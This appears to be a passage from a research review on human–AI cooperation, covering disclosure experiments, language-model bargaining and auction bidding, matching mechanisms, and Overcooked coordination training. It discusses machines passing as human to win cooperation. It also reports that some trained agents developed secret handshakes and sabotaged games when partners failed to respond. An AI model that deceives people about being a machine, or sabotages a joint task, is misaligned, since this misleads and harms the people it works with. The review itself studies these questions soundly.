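Americans trusted the AI agent about as often as they trusted a person, but were much less likely to reciprocate its trust. A first player who trusts an American can expect 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points if the American thinks she is a person, and 0.34 × 70 = 23.8 points if he thinks she is an AI agent, which is less than the 30 points she would get by stopping. An AI agent that predicts this does better by stopping, and the two players then share 60 points instead of the 140 they could have shared.

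In Japan, trusting was still worthwhile for an AI agent, with an expected payoff of 39 points. Japanese participants who exploited the AI agent also reported more guilt than Americans who did so, 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Karpus and colleagues say that participants in Japan were no more willing to exploit machines than people, but their results do not establish this. Japanese participants returned trust to AI agents 10 percentage points less often than to people, and the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

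The evidence for a difference between the United States and Japan is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, 49% of Americans cooperated with people and 36% with AI agents. Among Japanese players, 41% cooperated with people and 42% with AI agents. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant among players who expected cooperation.

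### What disclosure costs

If people treat machines worse, a machine could do better by passing as human. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 698 participants. Each played at least 50 rounds with one partner, either a person or a learning program called S++. About half received true information about which it was, and the rest received false information. This design separates the effect of what participants were told from the effect of how their partner behaved.

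Participants cooperated in 46% of decisions with the program, S++, and in 41% with people. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long defection, and it kept cooperation steady while cooperation between people declined. But participants who believed their partner was a machine cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not it was one, and this was enough to cancel the program's advantage.

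The first round showed no significant difference. The gap appeared in the second and third rounds, when participants could respond to what their partner had done. Similarly, the Americans in the trust game expected machines to cooperate but did not reciprocate. The program also lowered the payoff it aimed for as partners defected, and lowered it further when they knew it was a program, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Over many rounds, the effects of the label and of the players' behaviour can reinforce each other.

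Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who did not get this advice.

People react similarly to language models. Dvorak and co-authors had 3,552 people play classic economic games, including the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. According to the summary in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, people who knew they faced a language model showed less trust, cooperation, fairness and coordination. People also tended to delegate their own decisions to the model when the other side would not find out. Disclosure may therefore reduce delegation, and principals have a reason to hide their agents if people treat known agents worse.

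If the operator of a coordinating system discloses which participants are machines, people can decide for themselves how to deal with them, but the participants may gain less together. Concealing this may protect those gains, but it deceives some of the people who produce them.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machines should decide whether the machines may pass as human. A machine cannot ask each partner for permission without revealing what it is, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to prevent discrimination, though they grant that hidden bots are harder to justify. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, in comments to Nature Middle East (2019), favored a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological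 harm.

A public policy of concealment would also work less well than the experiment suggests. The participants deceived about S++ were sure their partner was human, but nobody could be sure under a known policy. Suppose that 30% of partners are machines, and that people cooperate 50% of the time with known humans and 40% with known machines. With disclosure, the average is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47%. If nobody can tell which is which and people respond in proportion to the odds, they cooperate with every partner 47% of the time. Cooperation with machines rises by 7 percentage points and cooperation with humans falls by 3, so the average doesn't change.

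People may not respond in proportion to the chance of meeting a machine. March's review includes an asset-market experiment by Farjam and Kirchkamp in which the mere possibility of computer traders made price bubbles smaller. In another experiment in the review, by Andreoni and Miller, people cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of meeting a program that repaid cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. They knew how the program worked, which suggests that disclosing a machine's strategy could recover some of the cooperation lost by disclosing that it is a machine. The advice that failed with S++ did not explain how S++ would respond to defection.

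The size of the cost also depends on what participants are bargaining over. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, labels mostly moved money from one player to another:

| Labels in the group | Average for "Human" players | Average for "AI" players | Average for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "Human" | 80.5p | — | 80.5p |
| Two "Human", one "AI" | 88.2p | 65.9p | 80.8p |
| One "Human", two "AI" | 87.3p | 75.6p | 79.5p |
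| Three "AI" | — | 76.8p | 76.8p |

Adding one "AI" player to a group of "Human" players left average earnings almost unchanged, because the other players gained what that player lost. Groups with three "AI" players earned 3.7 pence less per person than groups with three "Human" players, a difference with a p-value of about 0.05 implied by the published confidence intervals. When total earnings are nearly fixed, disclosure is more a matter of fairness to the people whom agents represent than of efficiency. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each defection can reduce the total.

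### Bots that help groups of people

Some machines improve results in games where people have little reason to exploit them. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions, and gave three positions to bots in some of the networks. Players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours shared one. Everyone's bonus shrank with time, so they all wanted the network to finish quickly.

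Random moves can help because a group may get stuck when each player chooses sensibly. Suppose four players stand in a line, and each must choose red or blue so that no neighbors match. They have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The middle two match, but if either switches, she matches her other neighbor instead. Now the first player switches to blue at random. The second player then matches both neighbors, so she switches to red. The line becomes blue, red, blue, red, and no neighbors match.

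Shirado and Christakis reported that bots with a small amount of randomness, placed in central positions, sped up the median solution by 55.6%. The bots helped most when the puzzle was hard, and they also changed how the human players dealt with one another. This result compares networks with and without bots, not bots that players could recognise with bots that they could not, and the abstract does not mention what the players knew. It therefore leaves open how much the bots would help if they were labelled as bots.

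In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied a public-goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Bots changed who was connected to whom by intervening in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game, although it usually declines in such groups. According to the article's highlights, the bots remained effective even when players knew that they were bots.

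This is a real exception, since players in a public-goods game can gain by letting others contribute. The bots succeeded by changing the connections between people, so most of the resulting cooperation was between humans. S++, by contrast, needed its partner to cooperate with it. Disclosure may reduce cooperation less when a machine arranges dealings between people than when it takes a share of the proceeds.

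The penalty also sometimes shrinks when the machine does take a share. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by de Melo and co-authors in which agents that displayed emotions such as joy and sadness received about as much cooperation as people did. Godazgar and colleagues mention studies in which labels had little or no effect when agents acted fairly or when the group shared a norm of cooperation.

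### Whether people get used to agents

All of these reactions could fade with experience. Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence that the gap changed over ten rounds, but their estimate does not rule out a large fall. The gap shrank by 0.4 pence per round, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 pence to a rise of 0.4. A fall of 1.2 pence per round would total about 11 pence between the first round and the last, which is most of the gap. In the experiment with S++, the penalty lasted through 50 rounds, although each participant met only one partner in one session.

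Experience may matter more when people can choose their partners. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jiang and co-authors, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, in which the effect of disclosure on people's choices changed as they learned from repeated interactions. Such learning requires accurate beliefs about what the machines do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied mixed groups in which players could not tell who was a program and wrongly believed that the programs contributed less than people did.

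Comparing experiments from different years does not help much, because the games differ and so does people's understanding of "AI". Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The bargaining experiment shows that the penalty persists in the United States despite familiarity with chatbots, but there is no earlier run of the same game to show whether it has shrunk.

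The bargaining experiment also depended on participants believing the labels. At the end, 9% said they had doubted that the AI players were machines, and their doubt probably reduced the measured effect. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group, almost a third are missing from the analysis, and the published counts do not show whether players labelled "AI" dropped out more often. Players who kept receiving poor offers may have been more likely to leave, which would make the gap among those who stayed too small.

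With real agents, people would react to the agent's behaviour as well as the label. An agent that bargains harder than a person might recover what it loses because of the label, or it might give people a better reason to exclude it. The stakes were small here too, with a maximum bonus of £3.06, and people might react differently to larger sums.

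## Experiments that put people and language models under the same rules

In the bargaining experiment with "Human" and "AI" labels, every player was a person and only the label changed. To find out whether software chooses differently from people, researchers instead have to change who decides while keeping the rules and payoffs the same. They can then compare the choices, such as how far each bid is from the best one, and the outcomes, such as how much the group gains.

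Comparing people and language models under the same rules requires both to have the same preferences, so experimenters assign them. In a method the economist Vernon Smith set out in 1976, an experimenter tells a participant that an item is worth $30 to her and pays her $30 minus the price if she buys it. A language model can receive the same figure in its prompt, along with an instruction to maximise profit. The match is imperfect because only the person takes home real money. The method also makes the agent's job easier than it is in practice, where an agent often has to guess how much its principal values an item.

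### Similar totals from different bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a chip-trading game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. The game has three players and two, three or four chip colours, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of each other colour. Each player makes three offers, which the other two accept or reject without seeing each other's answer.

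The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games. They then replayed the games from the same starting positions with the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a Bayesian program they had written for this game. The program assigns a probability to each set of valuations its rivals might have and updates those probabilities after every acceptance or refusal. It offers the trade with the highest expected gain and accepts any trade that benefits it. Each group contained only people or only one kind of software.

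The groups achieved these shares of the largest possible surplus:

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between GPT-4o and people were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the two are equal. In the three-colour game, the standard errors are consistent with a true gap of anything from about 7 percentage points in people's favour to 13 in GPT-4o's.

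The accepted offers in that game were far less alike:

| Who made the offer | Chips given per chip received | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian program | 0.94 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o offered many chips in return for a few, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it offered and was often refused.

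Generosity costs a player nothing if everyone else is equally generous. Suppose each trade creates $3, and a generous player keeps only 50 cents of it when she proposes, while a demanding player keeps $2.50. If two generous players each propose once and both offers are accepted, each gets $3, and so do two demanding players. But if a generous player meets a demanding one, she gets $1 and the demanding player gets $5. The total is $6 in all three pairings, so a researcher who measured only the total would miss the money a generous agent lost for its principal. Qian and colleagues warn of such exploitation but did not test it.

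The researchers attribute people's swaps of almost equal numbers of chips to a norm of fairness. Some participants said they had tried to be fair, but twice as many responses described maximising profit (112) as described collaboration (56). Swapping equal numbers of chips also doesn't split the gain equally, since a player who swaps ten chips worth 20 cents each to her for ten worth 90 cents each gains $7, whatever the other side gains. People may simply have found equal numbers easy to work with. About 90% of the offers from two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, exchanged one chip for one chip, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of offers that small models generate. The experiment does not show why equal swaps should be explained by fairness in people but by a limited range of offers in models.

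GPT-4o's generosity may likewise be partly due to arithmetic errors. The screen showed people how a draft offer would change their total before they sent it, whereas the models had to work this out themselves. The models' offers lost money more often than people's did, even though the models' instructions ruled out such trades. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on the offers that others accepted.

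GPT-4o also tended to trade too early. In one example from the paper, a player trades nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue chips for ten red, which would have gained her $2, but she has only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret, and GPT-4o had high rates of it because it accepted offers so readily.

The Bayesian program assumes that others accept any offer that benefits them. This gave it an advantage when it played with copies of itself, which always accept such offers. Its predictions would be less accurate with people, who sometimes refuse profitable offers.

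Results from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in May 2024, are weak evidence of how later models bargain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer but smaller model, did worse than people here, yet groups of agents using it did somewhat better than groups of people in *Choose Your Agent*. The prompt and the agents' setup may matter as much as the model.

### Which auctions people and models find hard

Bargaining has no single best strategy, so it is hard to say who played badly. This is easier in auctions because theorists can calculate the best bid. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues compared five models with people in seven auction formats. They simulated the human bids to fit published statistics from earlier experiments, such as the share of people who bid above their value, rather than running new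 sessions with people. Some of those experiments had five or ten bidders, whereas the models bid in groups of three, so the rules were similar but not identical.

Their measure of error is the average distance between the actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In a first-price auction with three bidders and values spread evenly from $0 to $49, the theoretical bid, or equilibrium, is two-thirds of the bidder's value. Someone who values the item at $30 should bid $20, so a bid of $25 is $5 too high. The average theoretical bid is about $16.30, so GPT-4o's error of 27.6% amounts to about $4.50 per bid.

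The formats also differ in what bidders know. With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, and these values may be independent or related. With a common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate. In a clock auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, and bidders can see when rivals leave only if the clock is open rather than closed.

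| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 14.8% | 32.3% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
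| Closed clock, related values | 5.8% | 0.5% | — | 1.3% | — | — |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | — | — | — |

(Claude here is 3.5 Haiku, Gemini is 2.0 Flash and Llama is Llama-3-8B. A dash means fewer than ten usable bids.)

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. The models also did better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions where there were enough bids to compare. Shah and colleagues ranked the five private-value formats by error, and the rankings for people and GPT-4o match on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs.

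That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random ranking of the five formats would agree with the human ranking at least this well about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). The individual comparisons are better evidence, particularly the one between first-price and second-price auctions, where the gaps are large and three models from different companies match the human result.

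The models' errors often differed from people's in size and direction. In the second-price auction with independent values, 67% of people's bids were above value and only 6% were below. Among the GPT-4o bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% were too low, and all such bids from Gemini were too low. Only Claude mostly overbid, as people do. The direction of the errors affects the price a seller receives. With three bidders and values from $0 to $49, theory predicts an average price of $24.50 in both first-price and second-price auctions. People's overbidding would raise the second-price average above that, while GPT-4o's underbidding would probably lower it.

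The other two models resembled people even less. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in the sealed private-value auctions, so there was hardly any error to compare across auction formats. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large errors everywhere, and its errors were larger in second-price auctions than in first-price ones.

Common-value auctions were hard even for GPT-5-mini. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is usually too high, so a bidder who does not allow for this will overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. In this experiment, each estimate could be up to $20 too high or too low, and the highest of three was $10 above the true value on average. People and all five models made larger errors under first-price rules than under second-price rules.

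The researchers also simulated an eBay-style marketplace with GPT-4o. When the auction ended at a fixed time, the winner placed its decisive bid in the last period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. Field studies found the same contrast between eBay and early Amazon auctions, which extended the deadline after late bids. The model's late bidding may have come from reasoning about the rules or from the many descriptions of eBay in its training data.

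### Why a rising price makes the best choice easier to see

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people bid better in clock auctions. Suppose a woman values an item at 80 and is considering a sealed bid of 70 in a second-price auction. At worst, bidding 80 gains her nothing, while at best, bidding 70 wins the item at a price near zero and gains her almost 80. To see that bidding 80 is never worse, she has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, one case after another.

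With a clock, she can see that it is safe to plan to stay until 80, which is what the item is worth to her, without thinking about what anyone else might do. At a price of 60, she gains nothing by leaving, and if she plans to stay until 80, at worst she also gains nothing. At 80, leaving gains her nothing, and staying longer can only win her the item at a price at or above its value to her.

The clock auction is therefore obviously strategy-proof, the stricter property that Guo recommends for language-model agents. The sealed second-price auction is only strategy-proof, because the worst result of bidding 80 is worse than the best result of bidding 70.

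Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether the same simplification helps language models. They used the sealed auction and a closed clock, with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. On average, the models bid below their values by these amounts:

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
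| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

Because the clock was closed, bidders could not see when rivals dropped out, so the improvement must have come from the form of the decision. The models' written plans suggest why they bid poorly in sealed auctions. The most common plan was to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin, as if winners paid their own bids.

Explaining the rule also improved the models' bids. When the researchers added to the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what she pays, the average error, counting overbids and underbids alike, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. It fell to $1.29 when they also explained the consequences of winning and losing. Both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the twenty prompt changes tested. Asking the models to think about their opponents made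 their bids worse. Telling them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% but had little effect on their bids, so the written plans were a poor guide to which prompts worked.

Another test kept the sealed bid but described it as the price at which the bidder would leave a rising-price auction. Earlier experiments had found that this description makes people bid more truthfully. Shah and colleagues report that it cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%. They argue that Gemini had little room to improve because it was already close to truthful, which could explain a lack of improvement but not why its error almost doubled. Claude's result is mixed, since its error fell but so did the share of its bids within 2% of its value, from 28% to 7%.

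A clock auction can also hinder an agent. GPT-5-mini produced the correct strategy at the start but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids from it. The clock's many small questions help people who struggle to choose a sealed bid, but they may be unnecessary for a model that already has a limit and could submit it as a single number.

### Rankings instead of bids

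Matching schemes assign people to schools or jobs without using prices. In the best-known procedure, deferred acceptance, each student applies to her first choice and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they compete on equal terms with those who applied earlier, and this continues until nobody is rejected. Students can't gain by submitting a false ranking, but some people submit one anyway.

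Zhu and colleagues compared this with a step-by-step version that asks students whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. This version is obviously strategy-proof, but it exists only for certain patterns of school priorities. With full rankings, the models put between 1% (GPT-4o) and 8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) of school pairs in the wrong order. In the step-by-step version, Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions and Claude made 16 in 194. The first set of figures counts wrongly ordered pairs and the second counts wrong answers, so they do not show that the step-by-step version was easier. Claude's error rate of 8% is surprising because the questions were easy, with the student's own preferences listed in order in each prompt. In the full-ranking version, a short statement that a rejection only redirects an application cut the error rate from 4.2%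 to 0.2%.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* covered a wider range of mechanisms, with five applicants and five places. The agents were copies of either GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study varied the preferences and whether the task was described as a job market, high-school admissions or nursery places, with 100 runs in each setting. A result counted as stable if no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to the partners they got, and as efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse.

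| Mechanism | How it works | Guarantee if rankings are truthful | Result with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Institutions hold applicants provisionally | Stable | Stable in at least 86% of runs in every setting |
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in random order | Efficient | Efficient in at least 99% of runs in every setting |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants exchange their priorities | Efficient | Efficient in 80–100% of runs in most settings, below 50% in some |
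| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Removes claims that displace others without helping their holders | Efficient | Efficient in 60–100% of runs in most settings |

A fifth procedure, the Boston mechanism, makes each acceptance final immediately, so a student whose first choice rejects her may find her second choice already full. This rewards students who misreport their preferences skilfully.

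The agents did much worse when they negotiated freely. When the researchers paired them at random for each conversation, no setting produced stable results in more than 60% of runs or efficient results in more than 46%. Results improved when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and occasionally matched those of the formal mechanisms. The study had no human negotiators, so it cannot show whether agents need formal rules more than people do.

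Agents reported their preferences truthfully substantially more often than people did under both deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version. In the human experiment used for comparison, by Cerrone and co-authors, 45–55% of people were truthful under deferred acceptance and 65–70% under the adjusted version, even though the adjusted version is not strategy-proof. The results for agents and people are fairly comparable because the agents received the instructions from that experiment and some of the same preferences.

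Strategy-proofness did not reliably predict the agents' honesty either. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but it did not always produce more truthful rankings than efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Top trading cycles is also efficient whenever all five applicants are truthful, so in the settings where fewer than half the runs were efficient, at least one agent must have misreported in most runs. If agents misreport independently, each was truthful less than about 87% of the time, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. A small error rate per agent can therefore make many outcomes inefficient. Those poor results came from the job-market version, so the description of the market may have contributed, although it did not change the incentives.

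### What a designer can carry over

If an auction house has tested its rules on people and now expects many bids from agents, the evidence gives it some reason to expect that second-price auctions will remain easier to bid in than first-price ones. It has much less reason to reuse a revenue forecast, because most models that failed to bid their value in second-price auctions erred in the opposite direction from people. Any protection that relies on people's habits also needs a new test. For example, people's refusal of lopsided offers limits what a hard bargainer can gain, but agents that accept almost anything remove that limit.

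Designers may also want to use models as cheap test subjects for rules meant for people. Shah and colleagues spent less than $400 on their GPT-4o experiments and estimate that a comparable human study would cost about $15,000. They recommend checking that several models reproduce known human rankings, using those models to narrow down the candidate rules, and then testing the remaining rules on people. The newest model may be the wrong choice, since GPT-5-mini's bids gave almost no indication of where people go wrong.

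The designer wants better play from agents that will bid for real principals, and newer models probably make smaller errors in simple auctions than GPT-4o and its contemporaries did. Zhu and colleagues also found that more capable models already played almost truthfully, so simpler interfaces and explanations could improve their play only slightly. This improvement in newer models may not extend to common-value auctions, where GPT-5-mini still made large errors, or to bargaining, where the best offer depends on the other party. All of these experiments grouped agents only with other agents, mostly copies of the same model, so none measured how agents perform in groups that include people.

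## Training studies: agents that must coordinate with people

Many agents learn through self-play, in which an agent plays a game many times with copies of itself and a training program adjusts its parameters towards the actions that earned the most reward. Self-play needs no human players and has produced agents that compete with human experts at Go and the video game Dota. However, an agent trained only with copies of itself can score well without learning anything about people.

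In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that this success depends on the games being competitive. In one of their examples, an agent plans for the worst and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 because its human opponent blunders. When the players share the reward, a blunder hurts both. An agent that relies on its partner to help reach a reward of 8 gets only 1 if the partner makes the wrong move.

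Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep left, and otherwise they bump into each other. An agent that trains in self-play, with a copy of itself, starts with no preference. If it happens to move right a little more often, right becomes the better choice for its copy too, and soon both always keep right. Another training run may just as easily settle on left.

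Each agent passes its own copy every time. If 90% of the people in the building keep right, the first agent, which also keeps right, passes 90% of them, while the second, which keeps left, passes only 10%. The second agent has learned a private convention, an arbitrary solution that works only with partners who learned it too. Its perfect score with a copy does not reveal this problem.

### A kitchen for two cooks

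Carroll and colleagues measured the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They earn 20 points for each soup and try to serve as many as possible in 400 time steps. One of the five kitchen layouts, Coordination Ring, is a loop in which the cooks collide unless they go round in the same direction.

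To model human partners, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games of people playing together on each layout. They then used behaviour cloning, which here meant training small neural networks to predict what a person would do next in each situation. They built one model from half of the recordings to serve as a training partner, and a second from the other half to stand in for a person in the tests.

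Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the human stand-in. Agents trained in a population of three had the same trouble. Both kinds struggled to match the score that a model cloned from human play achieved with the same partner. An agent trained with the cloned model as its partner did better.

Some of the drop occurs simply because people play less well than the agent's copies. To separate this from the effect of the training, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in, as an estimate of the best anyone could do with that partner. Let J(a, b) be the average score of players a and b, S the self-play agent, H the human partner and B the best agent for that partner. Then

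J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(B, H)] + [J(B, H) − J(S, H)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains even with the best agent for H. The second is the additional loss from training the agent as if H were another copy of S, which wrongly treats a human partner as an optimiser. If the three scores are 200, 150 and 90, the total drop is 110, of which 50 comes from H's weaker play and 60 from the agent's wrong model of H.

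Nobody can train the best possible agent for a real person in this way, but if another agent scores higher with the same people, the difference is a minimum for the score lost. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play and population agents in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), though smaller than in the simulations.

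That result excludes 41 games. In some of these the player did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others people got in the agent's way to see what it would do. Including these games raises the p-value for the comparison with self-play to 0.06. Games with deliberate obstruction provide little evidence about cooperation, but an agent's designer can't ignore such behavior because people also test the limits of real products.

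Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect was weaker because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until she gave way. Once she learned to do this, the team's score recovered, but the score does not count the effort she spent working around the agent.

### What each remedy assumes about people

Recording people is slow and expensive, so later researchers tried to simulate a variety of partners instead. Strouse and co-authors introduced one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, in 2021. Several agents learn by self-play from different random starting points. The researchers keep the finished agents, along with earlier versions that play less well, and train a final agent to play with all of them. The method assumes that people differ in their conventions and skill but all want the highest score.

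Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, dropped the assumption that people try to maximize the score. In one of their kitchens, the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more points over a game. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onions. When a person who prefers tomatoes puts some in a pot, the agent trained with that pool adds an onion, which produces a soup that matches no order.

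To address this, the researchers give each simulated partner a hidden preference, which is a random set of weights on events in the game. One partner might gain points for picking up tomatoes and lose points for picking up onions. Each partner learns to pursue its own preference while playing with an agent that pursues the official score. The researchers keep the partners that behave most differently from one another, add some that pursue the official score, and train the final agent with this pool.

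With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 277.9, while three agents trained without hidden preferences scored between 15.6 and 23.3. Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot 1.41 times per game on average, and the other agents never did. With people who cooked onions, the new agent still performed about as well as the others, scoring about 340 compared with their 325 to 344.

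Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of playing is optimal under some hidden preference. This result is weaker than it sounds, because every way of playing is optimal for someone who does not care what happens. As in the noisy-choice model, we cannot tell what a person wants from their behaviour alone. The proof also does not cover people who adapt, such as the players who learned to give way in Coordination Ring.

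Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the shared goal and looked for partners with different conventions. They counted a convention as new only if its players scored badly when paired with players of the conventions already found. Two cooks who take different paths to the same pot can still work together, so a different path alone does not make a new convention.

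Rewarding agents for low scores with other partners unintentionally led them to develop secret handshakes, such as leaving a plate in an odd place, and to sabotage the game if the partner failed to respond. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by starting some practice games from positions that mismatched partners had reached. The agent had to cooperate with its own copy from those positions, so it could no longer infer from a missed handshake that sabotage would be rewarded.

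In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged a score of 3.68 with the resulting agent and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25. Of the 25 players, 20 mostly followed the first convention in the set, the one that ordinary self-play had found. They may have moved towards it because their partner knew it. But if most people favour that convention anyway, a clash of conventions cannot be the main reason the self-play agent did badly.

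### Unfamiliar positions or clashing conventions

Another possible reason is that the agent reaches positions it has never seen. For example, a person may leave plates on several counters, which no copy of the agent ever did. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that training with a human model helped only by exposing the agent to more varied positions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea without human players.

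They trained ten agents separately by self-play and paired them with one another. Another ten also trained only with copies of themselves, but began their practice games from positions saved when members of the group had played together. These agents saw more varied positions without ever training with a different partner. The average scores were:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play, with a copy | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
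|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the layouts posed almost no problem from the start. In Forced Coordination, varied starts cut the gap between copies and other agents from 61 points to 8. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar positions, and that the game is a poor test of coordination. This fits less well with Coordination Ring, the layout in which cooks must agree on a direction, because a gap of 71 points out of 118 remained there. The saved positions also came from games among the same agents that were later paired for testing, so the partners were not entirely new.

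Their new version of the game makes coordination harder to avoid. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, and in some kitchens only one of them can see which soup to make. Self-play agents invent signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that an unfamiliar partner cannot interpret. In the simplest of these kitchens, they scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents, since serving the wrong soup loses points. Varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play reached 46, but none of the four methods came close to solving the new kitchens. People might do better by pointing or demonstrating, but the study did not test people.

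### Harder partners and new kitchens

A pool of partners may still miss the ones that an agent coordinates with poorly. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, use a second program to find them. It searches for simulated partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 80 with the agent has a regret of 120. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so its regret is low and the program does not select it. When the researchers had the program search only for low scores, it kept choosing such partners.

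The search covers only partners that a separate model, trained on simulated cooks who were trying to cooperate, can generate. The method therefore avoids saboteurs, but it assumes that people play somewhat like those simulated cooks. In a study with 40 people, the agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

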